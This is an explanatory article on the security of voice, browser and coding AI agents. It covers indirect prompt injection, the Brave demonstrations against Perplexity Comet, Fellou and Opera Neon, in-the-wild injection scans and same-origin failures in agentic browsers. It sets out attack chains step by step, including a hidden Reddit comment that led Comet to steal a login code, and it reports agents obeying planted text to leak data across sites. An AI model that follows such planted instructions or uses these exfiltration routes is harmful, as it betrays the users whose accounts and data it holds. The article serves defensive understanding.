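# Security of voice, browser and coding AI agents

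## Why an agent is a different target from a chatbot

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. Some agents answer phones for a bank or a delivery firm. Others operate a web browser for their owner, or write and run code. All of them take in material from strangers and hold some real authority, such as a logged-in email account, a developer's passwords or the right to change a customer's address. A chatbot that only talks has little authority to misuse. Since early 2023, security researchers have studied what this difference means for attackers.

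### The agent loop

By itself, a language model only predicts the next token in a text (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text and predicts again. A chatbot displays the result and waits for the user's reply. In an agent, ordinary software called the harness sits between the model and everything else. It supplies the model's input, runs the model's requests and enforces whatever permissions the developer has set.

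Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email. The harness builds a context, which is all the text the model receives on that turn: the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model cannot open the mailbox itself, so it emits a tool call, a structured request for the unread messages. The harness runs the call, gets ten messages back and adds them to the end of the context. Then the model runs again on the longer text. It may emit another call, to open an attachment or send a reply, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it.

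*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the cycle more finely, into perception of the request, retrieval of stored information, reasoning, planning, choice of an action, execution, observation of the result and reflection on the output. Simple agents skip some of these stages. Most of the attacks it reviews target reasoning and the choice of an action. About half of the attacks are specific to agents. Roughly two in five are attacks on the bare model that either carry over unchanged or do more damage once the model has tools. These are shares of published research, so they reflect what academics have studied, which may differ from what criminals do.

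### Instructions and data in one channel

In the email example, nine of the ten messages come from colleagues. The tenth comes from a stranger and contains a sentence addressed to the agent. When the model runs, that sentence is in the same text as the user's request and the developer's rules, all "glued together into a sequence of tokens", as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) put it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. A developer can wrap the stranger's message in labels, but the labels are tokens too, and training can only make the model more likely to give them weight. Developers can't simply train the model to stop following instructions in text, because following them is what makes it useful.

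In the resulting attack, which researchers call indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The idea goes back to a 2023 paper by Greshake, Endres and colleagues, *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker typed into the model. *Not what you've signed up for* considered an attacker who never interacts with the model directly and only leaves text where the model will later find it.

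One target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser. The researchers put instructions in a part of a page that browsers do not display. In one session, a researcher playing a journalist asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's job and name, and finally urged the user to click a link designed to send the name to the attacker. The hidden instructions were to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but they did not specify how. In another test, a mock email assistant read a malicious message and forwarded it to everyone in the address book, so that the text spread like a computer worm.

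Greshake and colleagues also found that Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, yet followed similar text when it arrived on a web page. Instructions in a code comment could steer GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, but the effect was much weaker in larger programs. The tools in the email test were mock-ups that served prepared content. Because the team reported qualitative demonstrations, the paper established that the attack was possible on a product with real users, but not how often it works.

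### Jailbreak and injection

A jailbreak is input a user gives a model to make it break its own rules. The user is the attacker, and the harm is text returned to the person who asked for it. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim. For example, they ask for a summary of their email, and the harness carries out a harmful action with their permissions.

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that many developers confuse it with jailbreaking and then ignore both. A developer who builds on a model can dismiss a chatbot's napalm recipe as an embarrassment for the company that made the model, but can't dismiss a stranger's email that makes their product forward a customer's private messages. The two attacks differ in who wrote the text and whose authority it uses. Their wording can overlap, and Greshake and colleagues used jailbreak phrasing in some of their planted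 text.

When a less privileged party gets a privileged program to misuse its authority on that party's behalf, security engineers have long called the program a confused deputy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical case. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. In the audit logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its job, which delays detection. Checking credentials does not help much, because they are genuine. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential may give a program access without establishing which actions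 anyone has authorised.

### Three questions to ask of any agent

An agent's attack surface is every point where an attacker can feed it input or make it produce an effect. Most of these points can be found by asking three questions.

1. Who can write what the agent reads? Some hostile text lies in wait on a web page or in public code. Some arrives by email. An attacker may also trick users into pasting it in themselves, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one.
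2. What authority does the agent hold? The answer covers the accounts it is logged in to, the files it can open, the commands it can run, and which of these a person must confirm first.
3. How can data or effects leave? Sending an email is the obvious route. A request for an image will also do, or a link for the user to click, because the web address itself can carry stolen text to the attacker's server.

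Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated data theft of this kind between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. That stops the theft, but the model is still just as likely to follow the planted text.

His "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. He argues that an attacker can easily steal private data from an agent that has all three, and that users can dependably protect themselves only by avoiding the combination. He is writing for people who assemble their own agents, for instance through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. No single vendor can protect these users, because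 each tool may look harmless until the user combines it with another.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule for developers. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

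If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve what the agent does. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam containing instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it runs in a test environment with nothing worth stealing. Without C, it writes only to trusted recipients, or sends a draft only after a person has checked it.

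The two formulas differ most in the third property. The trifecta covers only data theft, so it misses a planted instruction that deletes a project's files without leaking anything. Meta's "change state" property covers that case. Willison (2025) welcomed the rule for this reason in *New prompt injection papers*, but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter to its user's security. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

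The reply preserves the rule but makes it true almost by definition, and the hard part becomes deciding which systems matter. Counting by session is also difficult because planted instructions can outlast a session. Greshake and colleagues showed a mock assistant saving such instructions to its long-term memory and picking them up again after a reset. A developer who applies the rule therefore has to count the agent's own notes as untrustworthy input whenever a stranger's text could have shaped them. Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that some background tasks will not fit the rule because nobody is there to ask.

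### One hostile sentence in four systems

An attacker might write in a comment on a web page that the user wants the private records on file found and sent to an outside address.

If a user pastes the page into a chatbot that has no tools, holds no records and cannot send anything, the worst realistic outcome is deceptive text. This could be a false summary, or a request for the user's details with a link to click, as in the Bing Chat experiment. Either does harm only if the user is deceived by it.

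A browser agent reads the same comment while logged in as its owner. It can open the owner's mailbox in another tab, copy what it finds and submit it through a form. Other services send password resets to that mailbox, so one stolen reset message can give an attacker access to another account.

An attacker can plant an instruction for a coding agent in a bug report. The agent may have access to the source code, passwords for other services and a command line. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) list what attackers want from such agents. Their goals include theft, hidden backdoors in the code and changes to settings that keep the attacker's access open after the session ends. If the developer then publishes the program, the damage reaches people who have never used an agent.

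An attacker on the telephone speaks the malicious instruction aloud. This blurs the distinction between jailbreak and injection, because the caller is both the agent's user and the attacker. The victim is the company or the customer whose record the agent opens, and the agent acts with the company's authority. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a comparable hypothetical system that handles customer support tickets. In their example, the attacker gets in through a compromised scheduling component rather than by talking to an agent, then reaches the account-management functions and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. At worst, an attack on a telephone agent with similar powers could have the same result, disclosing one customer's data to another person and sending money to the wrong place.

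### Why the NCSC doubts that there will be a full fix

The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless website takes what a visitor types into a form and pastes it into a query. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database runs it, and the visitor may be able to read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

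Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because he saw that both involve mixing trusted and untrusted text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now considers the comparison dangerous. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. Engineers can enforce a boundary between commands and values in a database because it handles them differently, but a language model has no such boundary because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. The model processes that line as the same kind of text as the recruiter's instruction.

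David C concludes from this that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Existing defences filter for injected commands, train the model to give the developer's instructions priority, or mark which passages are data. He argues that they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. Filters for known phrases are especially weak because an attacker can keep rewording a sentence. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but, he argues, cannot fully repair this one.

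This argument, made in a signed blog post, is based on how current models work and does not prove that no future design could do better. The experimental evidence so far supports it. Willison describes a study in which researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past all twelve published defences they tried. He also quotes OpenAI's head of security calling the problem unsolved.

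If the model will sometimes obey a stranger, the protection has to come from outside the model. David C recommends fixed rules in ordinary software that limit what the agent can do, regardless of what the model outputs. He likes a principle from an exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools its owner would let that stranger use. He also advises logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong thing to build it on.

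David C fears that agents will repeat the history of SQL injection, which caused a decade of breaches before websites adopted safer defaults, but that this time there will be no fix to adopt. Later official advice reflects the same concern. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the NCSC urged human oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing, which means running an agent in an isolated environment that limits the files, networks and programs it can reach. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners including the NCSC is stricter. It limits organisations to using agents for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out an agent with access to someone's mailbox or bank account.

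## How a hidden Reddit comment took over an account through Perplexity Comet

Comet is a web browser made by Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine. Its sidebar assistant can summarise the page on screen, open and read other pages, and fill in forms for the user. According to Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*, Comet launched in July 2025 for subscribers, some of whom paid $200 a month.

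On 25 July, the browser company Brave told Perplexity that a Reddit comment could make Comet's assistant give away its user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib published the details in *Agentic Browser Security* on 20 August. Both work for Brave, which competes with Comet and was building its own browsing agent, so it had a commercial interest in the finding. Perplexity nevertheless acknowledged the flaw within two days of Brave's report.

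### From a page summary to a stolen account

The researchers, playing the attacker, hid instructions for the assistant in a comment under a Reddit post. They used a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The victim only had to open the post and click Comet's button for summarising the page.

A spoiler tag hid the comment's instructions from the user, who might otherwise have noticed them, but they were still in the text that Comet sent to its model. Comet did not separate the page text from the user's request, and the model followed the comment as if the user had written it. A visible comment might also have worked, since people often ask for a summary to avoid reading the whole thread.

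The assistant then opened the user's account page at Perplexity and read the email address there. A login session normally protects such a page. When someone logs in, the website gives their browser a small file called a cookie, which the browser sends back with each later request. The cookie shows that the request comes from a browser where the owner has logged in, but not that the owner wanted the request. The same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one website's code from reading another website's data, would have blocked a program running on the Reddit page, but it did not block the assistant because the assistant opened the account page as the user would.

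Next, the assistant needed Perplexity to email a one-time code, a short number for logging in without a password. The user was already logged in, which interfered with requesting a new code. To get around this, the researchers added a full stop to the end of Perplexity's domain name. The internet's naming system sends both versions to the same place, but a browser treats them as different sites and keeps their cookies separate. This let the assistant start a new login with the email address it had just read.

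Emailing a code protects an account only if no one but the owner can read the mailbox. Normally, a thief who knows the address can request a code but can't read it. This user was logged in to Gmail in the same browser, so the assistant opened the mailbox and read the code.

Comet then replied to the Reddit comment with the email address and the one-time code. Anyone who read the reply before the code expired could log in as the victim. One-time codes usually expire quickly, but an attacker could use a simple script to watch for the reply. A company filter that blocks unfamiliar servers would not have stopped this, because Comet posted the stolen data on Reddit, the site the user was already visiting.

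The demonstration took over one Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib also warn about banks, company systems and cloud storage, which they did not attack. The warning is reasonable for any service that relies on an open session or an emailed code. However, they don't report how often the attack worked.

### Whether Perplexity's fixes held

Perplexity put in a first fix on 27 July. Brave tested it the next day, found it incomplete and sent more details. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be patched, and Brave published its post a week later. It then added a note saying that further testing had shown that Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here", and that Brave had reported it again.

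PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying, "This vulnerability is fixed." That statement and Brave's may both be true, because Perplexity was talking about one vulnerability and Brave about a kind of attack. A fix could, for instance, reject the address with the extra full stop and leave other routes open. Brave's note does not identify which variants still worked, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem remained.

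Perplexity had already hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test for this risk before Comet's launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that the auditors showed could extract private information from a user's Gmail through the assistant. Like Brave, the auditors concluded that Comet was not treating outside content as untrusted.

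In October 2025, Brave published another attack on Comet, which lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. For *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib wrote instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background, which a person would probably miss. Comet extracted the words from the image and passed them to the model along with the user's question. A filter that inspects only the text of the page would not detect them. Because Comet's code is not public, the researchers could not establish how it read the image. Their timeline lists no fix between their report to Perplexity on 1 October and publication on 21 October.

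Brave had proposed four defences in August:

- The browser should separate the user's request from page text when it builds the model's input.
- It should check each action the model proposes against that request.
- Sensitive actions, such as sending an email, should wait for the user's confirmation.
- Agent mode should be separate from ordinary browsing, with no more permissions than the task needs.

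David C's objection that a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data applies to the first proposal. Chaikin and Sahib partly accept this, since they say the model's output remains potentially unsafe even after the two are separated. The last proposal looks strongest against the Reddit attack, because summarising a thread does not require access to Gmail, and an assistant without that access could not have read the code, whatever instructions the comment contained.

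Perplexity's later defences include BrowseSafe, a system that detects 91% of attacks according to The Decoder, which expresses doubt that any test set can anticipate the variety of attacks on the live web. Evoke Security (2025), a vendor's blog, describes a further layer in which Comet asks the user to confirm important actions, such as emails, calendar changes and purchases. If Comet had asked for confirmation before posting a public comment, the user could have stopped the Reddit attack at its last step.

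### The same weakness in Fellou and Opera Neon

Brave found related problems in other browsers. In Fellou, the user only had to tell the assistant to go to a website, not ask for a summary, because the browser then sent the site's content to its model. Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated visible text on a page as trusted, so the researchers put their instructions in visible text. They reported this on 20 August 2025 and published it two months later, again without recording a fix.

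Opera Neon, then in early public testing, followed instructions that users could not see. In *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, Chaikin and Sahib put instructions in a fully transparent element on a page they controlled. When a user asked for a summary, the assistant went to the user's Opera account page, read the email address and sent it to the researchers' server.

Brave and Opera describe the handling of the report differently. Brave says that Opera closed it as "Not Applicable" after three days and later called this an accident. Opera says that its system rejected the report because it lacked written steps to reproduce the attack, and that staff noticed the mistake during a routine check on 20 October. Opera deployed a fix less than eleven hours later, and Brave confirmed that its demonstration no longer worked.

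PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Brave found more injection flaws in 2026, in Mozilla's Tabstack and in Cotypist, a writing tool that runs its model on the user's own computer. Cotypist cannot browse or submit anything by itself, and a person has to accept each suggestion, so an attacker can do much less with an injection there.

### What a 10% success rate means

Opera rated the Neon flaw as low-risk. Its engineers' attempts to reproduce the attack succeeded only 10% of the time. They attributed this to randomness in the model, which can behave differently from run to run on the same page and request. They also argued that an attacker would have to lure the user to a particular page and get them to give the right command.

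A 10% rate is reassuring to one person who visits the page once, but the attacker cares about the total number of leaks. If each request for a summary has an independent 10% chance of leaking an address, a thousand requests would leak about a hundred addresses. The chance of at least one leak after *n* requests is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 50% after seven requests, 90% after 22 and 99% after 44.

Most visitors to a page would be safe because they use another browser or never ask for a summary. But suppose that 100,000 people visit and only one in a thousand is logged in to the vulnerable browser and asks its assistant about the page. At a 10% success rate, those 100 requests would lead to about ten thefts. The 90 or so failures would do the attacker little harm, particularly if the users never notice them.

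The 10% figure is uncertain because Opera does not say how many attempts it made. One success in ten attempts, for example, would be compatible with a true rate from below 1% to above 40%. The figure also covers only Brave's wording, tested at one moment. An attacker who could test other wordings against the browser might find one that works more often.

Opera's point about luring users has some merit, because the Neon demonstration needed a page whose underlying code the attacker could control, and a Reddit commenter doesn't have that control. But the Comet attack used an ordinary comment on a site that people already visit, and the "right command" in both cases was a request to summarise the page, one of the most common uses for such an assistant. Opera's low rating is easier to defend for the leaked email address than for an attack on someone who is also logged in to a bank.

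### Attempts on the open web

These were all demonstrations by security researchers, which raises the question of whether anyone else is attempting such attacks. During a separate dispute with another security firm, Perplexity told SecurityWeek that it was not aware of any attacks aimed at Comet users.

Google looked for prompt injection attempts in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers searched for familiar injection phrases. Most matches were articles about prompt injection, so they sorted the results with Google's Gemini model and then checked them by hand. The real attempts included pranks, requests for flattering summaries, and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. A small number aimed to steal data, and others told the agent to delete the files on the user's machine.

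Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%, but Google gives no count, so that could mean eight more cases or 800. Most of the malicious attempts were crude. Google's researchers judged that individual site owners were running experiments or pranks, and they saw few signs of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, so the scan is weak evidence about sites like Reddit, where Brave planted its comment.

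The best source for counts of injections on the web is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The study searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Site operators had placed four-fifths of them on their own sites, and only 1.8% were in comments or other user contributions. In a larger collection of 15,387 injections, which included results from two other search services, only 13 were attempts to extract data. Nine of those targeted the developer's instructions to the model and four targeted other secrets. These are minimum counts, because the search relied on known English phrases and would have missed disguised text and pages that show their instructions only to AI agents.

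Khodayari and colleagues also gave 100 of the injections to 13 models asked to summarise the pages. Small models followed the planted instruction in up to 8% of runs when they received plain text. Across all page formats, the rate for commercial models with undisclosed designs was 0.6%. Plain text was riskier than the page's full code, partly because it removes the clues that a passage was hidden from people. The full code also exceeded the input limit of some models, which then failed to produce a summary. In six runs, a model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway. None of the models had tools, so these rates measure how often models obeyed injections while summarising, not how often accounts were stolen.

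A March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sounds more alarming. It catalogues 22 techniques that attackers used on live websites to hide instructions, disguise them from filters or make them persuasive. Unit 42 says attackers are actively weaponising the method, though Palo Alto Networks sells products that detect such pages. Of the attempts Unit 42 recorded, 28.6% were meant only to produce irrelevant output, while 14.2% were meant to destroy data, which it classes as critical.

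Unit 42 had little information about which attacks succeeded, so it graded their severity by what the attacker wanted. A hidden instruction to delete an agent's database is therefore "critical" even if no agent with a database ever reads the page. One site owner asked for the word "cabbage" five million times, and two other sites had instructions for the agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. The most elaborate case was a scam ad for military glasses. Its page contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to persuade an automated reviewer to approve the ad. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working ad-review system.

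All three studies examined web pages, not the computers of people who visited them, so they could have found the comment in an attack like Brave's but not the theft. They show that attempts are common enough to find, that most are amateurish, and that very few target private data.

Later reports describe more purposeful attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* summarises two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented in July 2026. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them, then added instructions hidden from human readers. If an agent does its own searching, attackers do not have to wait for a victim to arrive, although Opera's assessment assumed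 they did.

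## How browser agents weaken the separation between websites

The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, stops one website's code from reading another site's data or changing its pages. It is the main reason people can safely open a page they don't trust while logged in to their bank. The policy did not stop the Comet takeover because it restricts the code of websites, not an agent that acts as the user.

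### A mail page with an advertisement in it

Suppose a user is reading messages on a webmail site that shows another company's advertisement in the margin. The advertisement is in a frame, a rectangle in which the browser loads a second page from a different address. The browser treats the two pages as separate, even though the user sees them as one.

The browser compares origins to decide whether code may read something. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin as the scheme (such as "https"), host name and port number of a web address. The port number usually stays at a default and does not appear in the address. Two pages share an origin only if all three parts match. Pages in different folders of www.example.com share an origin, but the "http" and "https" versions of a page have different origins, as do www.example.com and example.com.

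Code belonging to the mail page can read the messages because they have the same origin as the code. Code in the advertisement can read only the advertisement and whatever the user types into it, so it can send those to its own server but not the messages. The mail site can't read the contents of the advertisement either. The policy restricts only automatic transfers, so a user who copies an account number from one site and pastes it into another does not violate it.

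If the user asks an agent to summarise the page, the harness may put the user's private messages and the text of the advertisement into the same context. If the advertisement contains an instruction to copy the messages into a form inside it, and the model follows that instruction, the agent can type them in just as the user could. The same-origin policy still prevents the advertisement's code from reading the messages directly, but it does not prevent the agent from copying them into the form.

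### What the Washington study tested

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how often real products maintain this boundary. In late January and early February 2026, they examined seven products: Brave Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet. They tested Atlas both with and without its agent mode, in which it clicks and types for the user. Both researchers work at the University of Washington, and gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, paid for part of the study.

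The researchers' test pages were about a fictional person called Alice. She likes cats according to the outer page and horses according to a frame from a different domain. The researchers then asked each agent which animals Alice likes. If the agent mentioned horses, it had read the frame. They used other pages to test whether the agents could read hidden text, other tabs and the contents of password fields.

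The researchers recorded a behaviour as present if they saw it once. When an agent did not do what they asked, they tried at least three more times in new chats. The results therefore show what an agent sometimes does, but not how often it does it. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the model may have declined to do something that the harness would have allowed.

Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Comet read frames from other sites. The other products did not read frames even from the same site, which is stricter than the same-origin policy requires.

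### From an embedded frame to a submitted form

The researchers turned this access into a theft on Atlas in agent mode. It went as follows:

1. The user visits the attacker's page, which loads a page from another site in a frame.
2. The user asks the agent for a summary.
3. The agent reads the outer page and the frame. Text on the outer page tells it to include the frame's contents in the summary and to enter the summary into a form.
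4. The agent types the summary into the form.
5. The form submits itself, which sends the frame's contents to the attacker's server.

The theft also worked in the other direction, with a frame stealing from the page around it, and this matters more in practice. When an attacker's page frames a sensitive site, the frame usually holds nothing private, because many such sites refuse to load in a frame on someone else's page and browsers often withhold login cookies from framed pages. Neither protection stops a hostile advertisement in a frame on a mail page, because the user has opened the mail site directly and logged in.

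Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions because their agents read the frame and could type into a page when the user asked. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner had no planted instruction that these agents would obey. In their simplest test, the user told the agent to take any actions the page specified. Atlas in agent mode did so, while the other three refused. They did not try to write a more persuasive injection because other researchers regularly publish such injections.

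| Product | Read a frame from another site | Typed into a page for the user | Obeyed the test page | Theft across sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full attack on test pages |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No | Preconditions only |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | Preconditions only |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | Preconditions only |
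| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary chat | No | Only after switching to agent mode | Only after switching to agent mode | Not shown |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | Not shown |

Four months later, Wang and colleagues carried out a full attack on Comet that did not need a frame. In their benchmark, the agent first handles private information on one site, such as a bank or an airline, and keeps it in its history. The user then moves to a second site and asks for something harmless, such as a reply to a post. The attacker has planted instructions there for the agent to write the private information into the page.

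The team tried ten kinds of private site with five kinds of destination, running each pairing three times by hand on Atlas and Comet. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the information the attacker wanted. Their results add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs on Atlas. Comet lets users choose a model, and it leaked in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google Forms was the worst destination, with 29 leaks in 30 runs on Atlas, perhaps because the attacker there controls the whole form. Nearly all the pages were imitations with invented data, and three runs are too few to tell much about any single pairing, but the totals are far too high to dismiss as chance. The team did not test Chrome with Gemini or Claude for Chrome, so only the preconditions for a leak have been established for those two products.

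Wang and colleagues also found leaks without an attacker. They asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser agent, to summarise a page containing a frame from another site and to write the summary into a text box on the page. BrowserOS copied private data from the frame in every run, but never did so when it visited the two sites one after the other with no planted text.

### Passwords, forged actions and poisoned memory

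A password field displays dots, but the page's code holds the actual characters. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome both read these characters back to the researchers. An attack that steals data from other sites could therefore capture a password the user has typed but not yet submitted.

An attacker may also want the agent to act on another site rather than read from it. In cross-site request forgery, a long-standing web problem, a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site, such as the user's bank, which accepts it because the browser attaches the user's cookies. A planted instruction could have the same effect by getting an agent to fill in and submit the bank's own form. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider this possible on the same four products if an injection succeeds.

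Claude for Chrome would be the most dangerous of the four in such an attack, because it can run new JavaScript code inside any page or frame. In a demonstration, instructions in a frame led it to alter the surrounding page, which the same-origin policy would prevent the frame's own code from doing. Claude asked for permission first, and the researchers, acting as the user, gave it. The demonstration shows that the agent can make such changes, but an attacker would still need an injection that gets past the model's caution.

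An attacker can poison an agent's memory with false information, without planting an instruction. Atlas, Chrome with Gemini and Comet could draw on earlier chats when answering questions in a new tab. Near the end of the tests, Comet listed seven animals that Alice likes, collected from pages on different domains. If a hostile page had named a false animal, the list might have included it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest a more harmful case, in which a fake bank page supplies a false telephone number. The agent may recognise the page as fake at the time, but when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, it may no longer link the number to that page. They observed agents mixing sources and showing some confusion about which page a fact came from, but they did not carry out the attack.

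### Why OpenAI declined the report

The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the paper calls thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Mozilla's Firefox team and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared. A later University of Washington news release says Perplexity had also declined the report.

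OpenAI's reason is hard to reconcile with the theft on Atlas, which the paper describes as a full proof of concept. The paper also calls the injection in that test "simplified", so OpenAI may have wanted one that would work on an unsuspecting user against the product's normal defences. A team that handles bug reports can reasonably ask for that, but the researchers were reporting that the browser has no structural barrier to stop the agent from moving data between sites once an injection succeeds. Training the model to resist one more wording would not add that barrier.

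The paper recommends that users avoid browser agents for now. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's public FAQ, last updated in April 2026, only advises caution. It singles out Claude for Chrome as especially risky and says that Brave, Edge and Firefox have stronger security but more limited agents.

### Frames, page code, screenshots and logins

Firefox AI Mode shows that an agent can work with little access. When the user clicks a button to summarise the page, Firefox writes a prompt containing the text of the outer page, with no mention of frames, and shows it in the chat. The agent cannot click or type, so a sentence planted in the page could distort the summary but could not make the agent submit a form.

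Edge with Copilot ignored frames but read any open tab, including tabs from different sites, without asking the user. Brave, Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome required the user to add other tabs to a request. Edge's agent could not type into pages, so the researchers found no way for it to send anything out through a form.

An agent's exposure also depends on how the harness represents the page. Some agents receive the page's code, which can include text that the browser never displays. Atlas and Claude for Chrome both read hidden text in the tests. An agent that works from screenshots would miss such text, but Brave used faint lettering to show on Comet that an attacker can hide instructions in an image too.

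Screenshots also weaken the same-origin policy, because they combine everything the browser draws, including the mail page and the advertisement, into one picture. In agent mode, Atlas read the visible text in a frame but missed the text below it, and Claude for Chrome did the same with frames from other sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner infer that both agents read these frames visually. Developers who block access to a frame's code therefore also have to remove the frame from the screenshot.

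The separation between websites also depends on how the developer connects the agent to the browser. According to *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025), some developers use a browser extension, as Anthropic does with Claude for Chrome, while others control the browser through the interfaces that programmers use to test websites. Claude's extension can insert code into pages because it has permission to access every site.

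All seven products read pages as the logged-in user would see them, though Atlas in agent mode did so only after the user had switched on a setting. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports tests on several browsers in which the agent's requests automatically carried the user's cookies. A planted instruction could make the agent open a page where the user was logged in, read a name there and send it to the attacker inside a web address. In another test, a request for a summary silently logged the user in to the attacker's account, where the attacker could see anything the user entered. The vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so Trail of Bits did not name the products.

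Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser with none of the user's cookies or history. This would prevent both attacks, but the agent could not read the user's mail or order from their usual shop unless the user logged in again in that browser.

### What Chrome's site limits would stop

Google's published design tries to keep the user's logins available to the agent while limiting where it can use them. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes two lists of origins for each task. The agent may read from origins on the first list, and may read, click and type on origins on the second. When the planning model tries to visit a new site, a separate gating function checks whether the site is relevant to the task. This function never receives web content, so a hostile page can't pass instructions to it directly.

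Another model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the planner proposes against the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page text. If the action does not serve the goal, the critic rejects it and the planner must try again. Chrome also requires any web address the model generates to be a known public one, because a new address could contain stolen text. It asks the user before visiting banking or medical sites on a fixed list and before signing in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before making a purchase or sending a message.

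On the mail page, the advertisement's origin would not be on either list, so Chrome would withhold the frame and the model would not receive the instruction in it. In the Comet takeover, Gmail would be on neither list. Reddit would need to be on only the reading list, so the agent could not post a reply there.

The limits do much less against hostile text on a site the task requires. If the user asks the agent to answer their email, the mail site must be on the writing list. An email from a stranger has the same origin as every other message in the inbox, so a planted instruction to forward a private message crosses no boundary between sites. Trail of Bits demonstrated such a theft on Instagram, where a direct message led an agent to collect the user's contact names or parts of other messages. The agent could then send this data out through the Instagram chat itself.

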